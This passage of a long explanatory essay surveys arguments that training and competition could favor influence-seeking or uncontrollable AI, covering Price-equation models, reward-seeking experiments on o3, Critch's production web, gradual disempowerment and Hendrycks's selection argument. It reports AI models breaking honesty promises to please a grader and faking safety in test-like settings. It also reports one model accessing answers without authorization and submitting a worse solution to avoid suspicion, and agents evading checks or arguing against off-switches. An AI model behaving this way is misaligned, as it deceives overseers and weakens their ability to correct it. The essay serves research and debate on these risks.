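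Δ*T* = Cov(*w*, *s*) / E[*w*]

Here *s* is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without, Cov is the covariance between reward and trait, and E[*w*] is the average reward. The share of attempts with the trait rises from 20% to about 23% in the first round and passes 50% in the eighth. The formula is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait.

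A trait that makes no difference to reward has zero covariance and stays at 20%. If influence-seeking policies merely score as well as the intended ones, training neither removes nor spreads them. This leaves a gap in the argument for the bang, which needs these policies to be common from the start or to have some advantage. Christiano's point that many goals lead to influence-seeking is a reason to expect them to be common from the start, and flaws in the grader or in what the other policies have learned about the goal could give them an advantage. With even 1% more reward, the same trait would grow from 20% to more than half in about 140 rounds.

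A trait can spread during training without causing higher reward, if it is correlated with something that does. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which reward depends only on the quality of an action, while a separate trait is correlated with quality to varying degrees. Traits with a positive correlation became more common during training and those with a negative one became rarer, as the Price equation predicts. The paper also tests the equation on small language models. In principle, influence-seeking could spread this way if it tended to accompany general competence, but the equation can't show whether it does, so that would have to be measured.

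Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research study the more general question of which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies those pressures. They verified it across different reinforcement-learning setups.

Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a toy model, proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. If a developer spreads 1,000 rounds of training over ten kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind is reinforced in about 100 rounds. With 500 kinds of task, it is reinforced in two. A habit of working out what the grader will reward could be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds either way. In the toy model, enough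 extra variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is rarer at the start.

The toy model supports Christiano's broader idea that training can select for a general strategy nobody asked for, and Trait Selection Decomposition offers a way to measure the pressures involved. Neither shows that training spreads influence-seeking. To apply either to influence-seeking, a developer would first need a reliable way to recognize it.

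### Reward-seeking in o3

A related trait is reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to detect because a model that acts to please its grader and a model that acts to help its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes.

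They used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of a version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy used the style that the grader preferred in its own documents, the model was putting the grader's preference above the users'.

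The users' opposite preference matters because, in early trials with documents about only one party, models often assumed that the others would agree with it, so a change in style didn't reveal whom a model was trying to please. To check the final method, Højmark and colleagues trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

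Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. The results changed comparatively little during training when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the later versions hadn't simply become more responsive to anything they read.

The experiment also included a task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading documents that said the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of beliefs about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise at a rate close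 to 87%. Its honesty when told that the grader rewarded honesty therefore seems to have depended largely on the belief that honesty would be rewarded.

This is good evidence that one large training run made a model more sensitive to its grader, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The tests covered coding, the strength of the trend varied between tasks, and the versions tested had not gone through the safety training that companies add before release. In December, a programmer who writes as vigji tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect didn't appear. Olmo 3 is a different model with a different training recipe, so the o3 result may still be sound, but the effect doesn't follow automatically from training a model against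 a grader.

### From pleasing graders to seeking influence

A reward-seeker isn't necessarily an influence-seeker. One model might want high scores for their own sake, while another might want them as a way to avoid modification and gain power later. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking, since the two behave alike while a grader is present. Some people who looked at o3's reasoning thought the model wanted high scores for their own sake, which is the less worrying case. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who worked on the model replies that "we can't tell what it is".

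The first kind might also turn into the second. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that one deployed copy of a model could pick up an ambitious long-term goal, by chance or because somebody gave it a very ambitious task, and pass that goal to other copies through shared memory. The goal might then have to arise only once. The experiments on o3 didn't test this proposed mechanism.

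There is better evidence for Christiano's warning that tests reward the appearance of good behavior. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in which language models learned to appear safe only in situations that resembled tests. In some cases, this kind of hidden shortcut became more common while the model's ordinary performance score held steady or improved. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

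The o3 experiment depended on the kind of advantage that Christiano says an immune system needs. When researchers state a grader's preference in the prompt, some models recognize the test and choose the answer they think the evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues avoided this by training the belief into the model, and found no clear case of a model suspecting that somebody had planted it. The method may stop working on models that can detect planted beliefs.

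Training might also spread good traits by the same process. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations, and asked whether these traits would carry over to other situations. Good scores on alignment tests wouldn't fully answer that question, because a model that had only become better at guessing what graders want could also score well. Applying the o3 method to these models, with documents claiming that the grader had stopped rewarding honesty, would help distinguish such a model from one that had learned the traits.

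## The production web, and whether obedient AI would prevent it

Both of Christiano's scenarios begin with a failure of intent alignment. Andrew Critch doubts that fixing this failure would be enough. His *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes an economy in which competition between automated companies takes control away from people and eventually kills them, although no single company or AI system is to blame.

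### From management software to an economy without people

The story starts with competing technology companies using an algorithm that combines language processing and planning to build management assistants. These assistants read a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff and settle disputes between employees without them. Companies that keep making decisions the old way fall behind, so automated management spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes up to the chief executive.

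The most automated companies negotiate and close deals fastest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Builders, utilities, suppliers of materials and robotic factories form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. One company then develops an assistant that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired their human workers with generous packages and replaced them with software and robots.

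At first people do very well, because the web sells them plenty of goods at very low prices. But human-run banks are too slow for it, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they would have audited. Nobody can bring a legal case either, because courts judge competition cases by harm to consumers, who are benefiting from the low prices. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for basic needs and can't shut it down. Its factories gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without.

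### A process that doesn't depend on who carries it out

Critch tells the story in three versions, all of which end in human extinction. In the second version, the first product is a coding assistant, so engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In the third, some banks automate and keep the web's companies as customers, and governments demand regular reports on what the companies spend and why. Some countries then relax their rules, attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries follow them or fall behind. People ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

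Critch calls what the versions have in common a robust agent-agnostic process, a social process that continues whichever agents carry out its steps. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of the walkers, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can take the lead along the way. Someone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's plan than to talk that person out of going. Similarly, Critch thinks shutting down or realigning one AI company may be harder and less useful than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

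A process this robust probably has a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from its course. A thermostat turns on the heating whenever the room gets cold, whatever the cause. Competitive pressure works similarly in Critch's story, because slow producers lose business regardless of why they are slow. If banks hold up deals, companies can bypass the banks or the banks can automate, and in both cases software ends up handling the money. Critch can therefore predict the trend without predicting the order of events. He warns against treating the process as an agent with its own wishes.

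However, a thermostat can't keep a room warm if an open window in January lets out more heat than the heating can supply. One reader of the post objected that Critch assumes companies quickly adopt whatever is most efficient, when large firms can stay inefficient for years and customers may rebel. Critch also acknowledges research on races to the top, in which competitors raise their standards. He wrote all three versions to end in the same place, so they illustrate what a robust process would look like but aren't evidence that this one is robust. Better evidence would be cases in which the trend continued after somebody removed an important participant.

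### The automated chief executive

In a long reply to the post, Christiano mainly asked why a company whose AI serves its shareholders would ever stop serving them. He argued that such a company would automate, trade and grow as fast as any rival, then spend the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Competition explains why companies produce a lot, but not why their owners never get anything they want. If oxygen became scarce, an aligned company should put as much effort into securing it for its owners as other companies put into securing electricity for their factories.

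Critch answered with a story about a board of directors. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the directors' corrections keep it close to what they want. Then the directors notice that the meetings slow the company down, so they tell the chief executive to act without consulting them. It warns that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board would prefer all boards to keep the meetings, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle. The meetings are like the filters in Alexander's fish-farm example. The AI follows its instructions at every step, and the company still ends up less aligned with its directors.

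Christiano considers this chief executive simply misaligned. It keeps the directors content from day to day while drifting from what they want, which is what he would expect from AI if alignment research had made no progress. An aligned chief executive could run the company without daily supervision and still hand back its assets when the owners asked.

Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano might be picturing different kinds of meetings. If a small team could correct the AI in a couple of days, it sounds only slightly misaligned, as Critch says. If correcting it took a large fraction of the effort of training it, Christiano's description fits better.

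Economists describe this kind of delegation as a relationship between a principal, such as a board, and an agent who acts for it. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), differing goals cause trouble only when combined with unequal information, because a principal who knew everything the agent knew could in theory write a contract that made the agent serve the principal. That supports part of Critch's story. Once the meetings stop, the directors know less about what the chief executive is doing, so a difference in goals that they used to manage easily could start to hurt them.

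*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) distinguishes control failures from cooperation failures. In a control failure, an agent doesn't act as its principal wants. In a cooperation failure, agents follow their principals' objectives but together produce a bad result, as when self-driving cars all choose the same route and cause a traffic jam. Christiano sees the production web as a large number of control failures. In Critch's account, the boards' failure to cooperate causes the loss of control. But his boards give up alignment only because it slows them down. If an AI could stay aligned without the meetings, the boards would lose nothing by insisting on alignment, and the scenario would go no further. Much of the dispute therefore depends on the alignment tax, which is researchers' term for the disadvantage of using an aligned system instead of an unaligned one.

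### Do small errors multiply?

Critch also objected that Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. Critch prefers to think of it as a matter of degree, and he warned that numbers close to 1 can't safely be rounded up. If 0.9999 is repeatedly multiplied by itself, the result falls to half after about 6,900 multiplications and to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ after a million, whereas 1 would stay at 1.

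The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if the errors compound. That might happen if each AI system designed the next, passing on its own flaws plus a few new ones. But if one system makes a million separate decisions and each is 99.99% as good as its owner would like, the owner loses 0.01% overall.

Correction makes an even bigger difference. Suppose each step removes a fraction *ε* of a system's alignment, and people or other AI systems then repair a fraction *c* of whatever is missing. Alignment doesn't go to zero. It settles at roughly:

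*c* / (*c* + *ε*)

With Critch's error of 0.0001 a step and a repair rate of 0.001, alignment settles at about 91%. If the repair rate falls to 0.00001, it settles at about 9%. This suggests a better version of Critch's argument, since canceling the board meetings would lower the repair rate. A very small error is no protection if repair is slower still. (Both men agree that real alignment is messier than a single number.)

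In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) expects people to assign millions of AI systems to alignment research, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If these systems are aligned enough to make some progress, their successors should be better aligned and make more. If they aren't, they may make little progress or even sabotage the work. He therefore suspects that AI systems are unlikely to stay half-aligned. But he also considers that alignment may get harder as AI systems become more intelligent and their activities more complicated, in which case the AI researchers might never catch up. Critch doubts that nearly aligned systems reliably improve toward full alignment.

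Experiments on language models don't settle this, but they suggest that errors don't always grow. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) tested models that could pass harmful tasks to a subordinate model. Delegation made harmful behavior more common when some models were in charge, but a strongly aligned model in charge could act as a filter. The test involved only one layer of delegation, far fewer than a million.

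### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, had already considered when people with aligned AI could compete with AI that wasn't aligned with anyone. He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that captures about as much influence. "Stealing" means copying. The influence has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to use it for.

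Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can do whatever the AI does, each should do as well as the AI, so people should keep about 99% of the influence over the future. They invest, build factories and design better computers exactly as the AI does, and behave differently only when they spend what they have earned. Under this assumption, unaligned AI has no higher fitness than aligned AI, so competition wouldn't select for it.

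Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that alignment is hard. It may be much easier to build AI and institutions that pursue something easy to check, such as money, than ones that pursue what people actually want. The 99% would then be competing with worse tools.

People are also physically fragile. An unaligned AI could start a pandemic or cause a famine without harming itself, and people couldn't profitably copy that strategy. The argument from 99 equal groups also treats one side's loss as the other side's gain. In a conflict where both sides can lose, an AI that doesn't mind destruction can demand concessions by threatening it. Finally, an AI might persuade people to use their influence for its purposes.

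People also care about things other than the distant future. If the AI in the example spends everything on long-run influence while people spend only a tenth of what they have, the ratio of AI to human spending is 1 to 9.9, and the AI gets about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time loss, which people might partly recover by taxing savers. In the discussion, he said he was particularly worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

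Wei Dai, a frequent participant in these debates, objected that an AI that defers to its user should lose to one that doesn't have to, because people make mistakes and often can't understand complicated strategies. Christiano replied that the user can give a very broad instruction, such as to make money while making sure the user stays in control of the company and its profits. This may well answer the objection about competitiveness, but a person who gives that instruction will understand little of what the AI does to carry it out. Strategy-stealing could therefore leave people able to stop or redirect an AI system but unable to follow its work.

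The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described another possible failure in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*. Arms races and similar traps leave every participant worse off, so all of them would welcome an agreement. But he also imagines "locusts", agents that want only to consume resources and expand as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else couldn't copy that strategy without destroying what they wanted to use, and no agreement would appeal to a locust, because burning resources is what it wants. How much this matters depends on whether defenders have the advantage in space. One commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that they do, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose around 20% of the future's value in expectation.

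### What it costs to keep human values

Even if unaligned competitors have some advantage, Christiano thinks it would be too small to matter unless alignment itself turns out to be hard. He gives the example of someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99%. He estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is nearer a third, since 10,000 raised to the power (0.95/0.99 − 1) is about 0.69. In either case the person is thousands of times richer than before, and the 5% they spend would pay for a great deal of comfort and safety.

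The argument relies on a distinction Carlsmith explains between who does the work and whose values direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. Similarly, human labor may become hopelessly uncompetitive while AI workers pursue human values as efficiently as any other values.

Critch accepted that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years. In his scenario, two cultures both want to preserve human values, but a subculture that cares more about efficiency develops within one of them. The change is too subtle for leaders to act on. The subculture's automated companies make the first culture more productive, and the second culture copies them to keep up. Christiano asked what made the subculture better at gaining influence, since people who care about human flourishing can invest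 too.

Critch suggested that the production-minded parts of both cultures would cooperate easily because they share a simple aim. Christiano considered the example of widget manufacturers in the United States and China. An American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would lose to one that charged for them, so competition should eliminate this kind of cooperation. Critch replied that two firms could still make deals that benefited both, but so could firms that serve human values. Christiano's argument is stronger on this point, because Critch never identifies an advantage that only the production-minded firms would have.

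However, the savings example only counts what people consume. Human oversight takes time as well as money. If waiting for human decisions halved a company's growth rate, it would have grown only 100-fold by the time its rivals had grown 10,000-fold, and its size relative to them would have fallen to a hundredth of what it was. So preserving human values may put a company at little disadvantage if an AI can serve them without waiting for anybody, but at a large one if a person has to approve each decision.

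### Could aligned AI arrange the cooperation?

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, suggested in the discussion of Critch's post that people who have AI that serves them individually can ask it to design AI that cooperates. She added that uncooperative AI systems would have an incentive to make themselves cooperative if they detected even a small chance that others would do the same. A system that cooperates only with other cooperators gains when it meets one and risks little when it doesn't. Another reader asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't each tell their boards where the competition was heading and propose a deal.

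For this to work, an AI system must be able to tell which others will keep their promises. Davidson describes how that could fail between countries. One country's AI can't be sure of another's without inspecting its code and training data, but the second country won't allow the inspection because it can't trust the first country's AI either.

In the discussion under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author asks whether collective action problems get "easier to solve as everyone gets smarter together, or harder", and is unsure. If several small states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might compete to be the first to make an unbreakable commitment.

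Carl Shulman expected cooperation to succeed, at least where survival was at stake. A few large powers control much of the world's economy and can coerce the companies within their borders. Honest AI advisers would tell these powers' leaders that unrestrained competition was going to kill them. These powers have also so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single AI system at no more than about 3%.

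### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit and colleagues published four years after Critch's post, explains why economies and governments serve people at all, which Critch mostly takes for granted. Part of the reason is deliberate control, such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but Kulveit and colleagues think a larger part is that institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP. A business that wants customers has to make things people like, and people can afford them mostly because other businesses need their work.

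States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator needs security forces who will obey him. This has given governments a reason to educate their citizens and, in many cases, to extend their rights. A government funded by oil revenue depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues expect profits from AI to have a similar effect on many more governments. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse an order.

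Competition rewards institutions that stop needing people. A company that replaces its workers with cheaper AI gains on its rivals, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers risks falling behind one that doesn't. Some of the change can happen before AI takes over the work. If firms expect AI to do a kind of work, they stop training people for it, and then they need the AI.

Remedies in one area can create weaknesses in another. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and give everyone an income. But citizens who once funded the government would then depend on it for money, while it would need them less. AI systems that produce most of what people read and watch could make this change seem natural. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but have little say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle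 to afford food and land because AI systems can use the same resources more profitably.

The oil states are among the best evidence for this argument, but they don't all fit. Norway found oil and stayed a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong. Institutions that people built when governments needed their citizens may survive long after that need has gone.

Two papers describe the early stages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their output drifts away from human values, important work could become less aligned before anyone has handed control to a machine. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a chain in which institutions cut human deliberation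 because it looks slow and expensive, and people lose the abilities they no longer use and eventually can't contest the decisions.

### Who would lose power?

Fabien Roger, commenting on Kulveit and colleagues' post about their paper, asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power. He accepted that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing, but saw no large gap between shareholders' interests and what companies do. He also wondered what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the economy built gold statues for AI gods. Ryan Greenblatt doubted the scenario was plausible if researchers solved alignment without adding much cost, and worried more about a few people using AI to seize power.

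Davidson gives the fullest version of this reply. He argues that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people and can have AI advisers invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition from newly made copies would push those wages down toward the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever was left. Most people might lose their influence, but he can't see how the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would lose theirs. They could ask a truthful AI what was about to happen, and there are few enough of them to reach a deal. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

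In response, Kulveit asked whom the AI systems would be aligned with. He expects a government's AI to serve the government as an institution rather than the people who nominally run it. Britain still collects taxes in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how the money is spent. Another commenter pointed out that British kings knew they were losing power. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up the rest of their power partly because they had seen what happened to those who refused. Formal authority can become empty, but in this case violence was a major cause.

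A second co-author's answer is harder to dismiss. He expects safety and performance to conflict so sharply that companies won't use a solution to alignment even if researchers find one. Davidson's reply assumes that AI is aligned, but if the co-author is right, competition would prevent that. The argument again depends on the size of the alignment tax, as it did for Critch's boards.

Steven Byrnes raised a different difficulty, which he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom". An AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people won't make them wise. If a leader would rather not hear that a favorite policy is leading to disaster, an obedient AI may respect that preference. Davidson worked out a similar scenario, in which companies sell AI that flatters its users and then come to believe their own marketing. He found it more convincing than he had expected, but still thought leaders would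 want honest warnings badly enough to get them.

The main objection from 2026, in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. Their society slides toward disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies have strikes, political movements and open conflict. People also react to what they expect, so fear of losing control to AI could change politics long before anyone loses it, just as a rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail. This is a fair criticism of Critch's control loop as well, since he describes the pressure toward automation in much more detail than any pressure against it. But unless a backlash changes what competitors gain by automating, the pressure to automate will return when the anger fades. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the companies that profit from automation to lobby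 for it.

Loss of control also isn't always permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) doesn't count dependence on AI or temporary delegation to it as permanent disempowerment. A board that has canceled its meetings can resume them if it still has the authority and can bear the consequences.

### What each side would expect to see

Both sides expect companies with capable AI to drop most human approvals, and Davidson agrees that most people could lose influence to a small group of owners, so neither development would show who is right. A more revealing test would be what happens when the owners of a highly automated company ask it to change direction, pay out its profits or close. Christiano would expect a company with aligned AI to comply, even after years without supervision. Critch would expect the owners to find that the company had made many compromises they disliked and couldn't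 undo without losing ground to rivals. Kulveit would look at whether the people with formal authority could still change what the institution does.

The sides also disagree about what happens as alignment research improves. If better methods make alignment easy, Christiano and Greenblatt would expect companies to adopt them, because owners want AI that serves them. Critch's story about the boards implies that companies would stop at whatever level of alignment kept them competitive and give up any further improvement to move faster. The gap between the best available alignment methods and those companies use would stay open or widen.

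A third comparison, of how well AI helps parties cooperate, may be possible early. Companies could use AI negotiators for ordinary problems, such as overfishing or congestion, well before governments trusted them with an arms race. If Kosoy and Shulman are right, better negotiators should settle more of these disputes, including ones where each party could gain by cheating. If the negotiators mostly find cleverer ways to make threats and hold out for a larger share, obedient AI will be much less help against the production web.

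## Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favors AIs

Critch and Christiano disagreed about what would happen if companies had AI that did what its owners wanted. Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, doubts that competition would leave companies with such AI. He argued in a 2023 paper that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI agents help them beat their rivals, so those agents will become more common. He concluded that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build ones that aren't.

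In Hendrycks's main illustration, companies give their agents broad goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, along with rules such as "don't break the law". A less scrupulous company changes the rule to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent may behave legally nearly all the time, but it can also break the law when doing so would help and nobody would notice. It therefore does a little better on average, and other companies start to use agents like it.

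In Hendrycks's scenario, overseers stop checking their AI after months without having to correct it. Companies give agents vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some agents persuade their owners that an easy off-switch makes an agent less reliable. Once AI systems design their own successors, people also lose influence over what those successors are like.

An extra option helps only an agent that uses it well. Suppose a violation would earn a company $100,000, with a 5% chance of a $3 million fine. The expected fine is $150,000, so the violation would lose $50,000 on average. An agent that puts the chance of getting caught at 1% would go ahead, and over many such decisions it would lose to a rival that never breaks the law. Hendrycks's argument is strongest for agents that are good at judging when people are watching.

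### Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets three conditions for natural selection, which he takes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: members of a population differ from one another.
- Retention: later members tend to resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions involves genes, so they can apply to technology. Web browsers, for example, differed from one another, each version kept most of the previous one, and users abandoned Internet Explorer for faster and safer rivals such as Chrome. Chrome's design spread partly because Microsoft adopted its underlying technology for its current browser, Edge.

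AI systems vary because armies, businesses and private users want them for different jobs. Developers also have a reason to maintain several models, since a varied group tends to be more accurate than a single model. New systems retain features of earlier ones because developers modify existing models and, even when training from scratch, reuse designs and data that worked before.

AI systems differ in fitness partly because customers prefer those that are accurate and cheap. But Hendrycks thinks that being hard to switch off or seeming useful also helps a system spread. For example, people who rate a model's answers may reward it for agreeing with their mistakes.

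These conditions are easy to meet, and Hendrycks's other examples include languages, musical genres, legal systems and car designs. He doesn't consider everything that meets them dangerous, since car designs aren't agents and political parties can't exist without people. Meeting the conditions shows that AI evolves in a broad sense, but not how fast or in what direction. He says the strength of selection depends on how quickly AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how hard their users compete.

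### What the Price equation adds

The formula applied earlier to traits in reinforcement learning assumed that successors have the same trait as their predecessors. The full Price equation drops that assumption:

mean(*w*) · Δmean(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* · Δ*z*)

Applied to agents that may or may not evade human checks, the symbols mean:

- *z* is an agent's trait value, 1 if it evades checks and 0 if it doesn't.
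- *w* is its fitness, the number of successors it leaves in the next generation.
- Δ*z* is the average trait value of its successors minus its own.
- mean(*w*) and mean(*z*) are averages over the present generation, and Δmean(*z*) is the change in the average trait from this generation to the next.
- Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if agents that evade checks leave more successors.
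- E(*w* · Δ*z*) is the average of *w* times Δ*z* over all agents, so a change in the successors of a widely copied agent counts for more.

The equation follows from the definitions. The average trait in the next generation is E(*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)) / mean(*w*). Multiplying this average by mean(*w*) and subtracting mean(*w*) · mean(*z*) gives the two terms on the right side of the equation.

Suppose 50 of 100 agents evade checks, and each of them leaves 1.2 successors on average, while each of the others leaves 1.0. The next generation has 60 evading agents and 50 others, so the evading share rises from 50% to about 54.5%. In the equation, mean(*w*) is 1.1 and the covariance is 0.6 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 1.1 gives the increase of about 4.5 percentage points.

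If developers find 5 of the 60 evading copies and retrain them to accept checks, there are 55 of each kind and the evading share is back at 50%. Retraining those 5, about 8.3% of the evading copies, makes the last term −0.05, which cancels the covariance. If developers retrained 10% of the evading copies in every generation, the evading share would settle at 40%. If they retrained more than about 16.7%, it would fall toward zero.

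So even if agents that evade checks have a 20% fitness advantage, developers could stop them from spreading without catching most of them. But developers would have to detect every type of evasion. Suppose they eliminate all the evasion they can find, but 1% of agents evade checks in a way that no test detects. If those agents keep their advantage, they will outnumber the rest after about 25 generations. If a generation means a major new model, developers would have years to improve their tests. But Hendrycks also imagines AI systems that modify and copy themselves several times within minutes. At that rate, 25 generations could pass in an afternoon, provided the copies could find enough computers to run on.

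An appendix to the paper gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, which also requires that successors not drift systematically away from the trait. Retraining produces this kind of drift, so a population of AI agents can meet all three simple conditions while the trait that selection favors becomes rarer.

### Why evolved AI might not be kind to people

Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it spreads an organism's or a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not anyone intends it. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs equally would soon disappear.

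Animals also help one another, so natural selection doesn't always produce ruthlessness. One reason they do is reciprocity. An animal may help another that is likely to return the favor, or gain a reputation for helping that brings it help later. Reciprocity could also work between people and AI systems of similar ability. But Hendrycks expects far more capable AI systems to gain little from cooperating with people, much as people gain little from cooperating with ravens. AI systems might still benefit from cooperating with each other.

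Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that selection favors helping when:

*r* · *b* > *c*

Here *r* is the relatedness of the two animals, *b* the benefit to the one receiving help and *c* the cost to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so selection favors helping a sibling only if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Hendrycks's paper states the inequality backwards, but his lecture slides have it right. He puts the relatedness of people and AI near zero, and thinks kin selection would make AI systems favor one another. Although language models contain a great deal of human writing, helping a person spreads a model's own design only if the person then uses or recommends the model.

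Groups whose members cooperate can also outcompete groups whose members don't. This would protect people only if mixed groups of people and AIs did better than groups of AIs alone, and Hendrycks doubts that they would once AIs surpassed people at everything.

Finally, very intelligent AI might work out what is morally right and do it. That would protect people only if reasoning can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AI acts on them. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of being true, the chance of all three being true would be about a third. Hendrycks gives the example of an AI that concludes it should maximize happiness, then replaces people with digital minds that need less space and energy. He has more hope for protections that people design, such as better training incentives and institutions.

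Hendrycks's case against reciprocity is convincing for AI that no longer needs people. But as long as people own the data centers and choose which AI to pay for, an agent that displeases them is likely to spread less.

### How much "selfish" has to mean

Hendrycks defines selfishness broadly enough to include AI that doesn't fight its makers. An AI that takes over a task and leaves a worker unemployed counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of humans. So does an AI that helps developers build more capable but less understandable models. The power loom would also fit the definition because it displaced hand weavers, even though mill owners could always turn it off.

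In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich warn against inferring danger from such a broad use of the word. One could describe the genes of cocker spaniels as manipulating dog breeders, since people breed more of them because they like their floppy ears and soft fur. That description isn't strictly wrong, but it is no reason to fear the dogs.

Some of the argument's conclusions require AI to be selfish in a stronger sense than others. Mass unemployment could result from AI that is selfish only in the way the loom was. For people to lose oversight, traits that make AI harder to check, correct or stop would also have to help it spread. The AI wouldn't need to intend this, just as an opaque payroll system could last for decades because replacing it is too much trouble. Human extinction, or a takeover that people couldn't reverse, would probably require AI that acts to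 prevent people from stopping it and is capable enough to succeed.

Hendrycks recognizes some of these differences. He considers AI that intends to be selfish especially dangerous, but he says that selfishness in his sense doesn't always involve seeking power or self-preservation. For example, elephants in places without predators have evolved to be smaller and weaker. Evidence that AI is displacing workers therefore isn't evidence that it will resist control. His argument about oversight is stronger, because he gives a direct reason to expect that AI will last longer if it is hard to deactivate.

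### Whether developers are breeders

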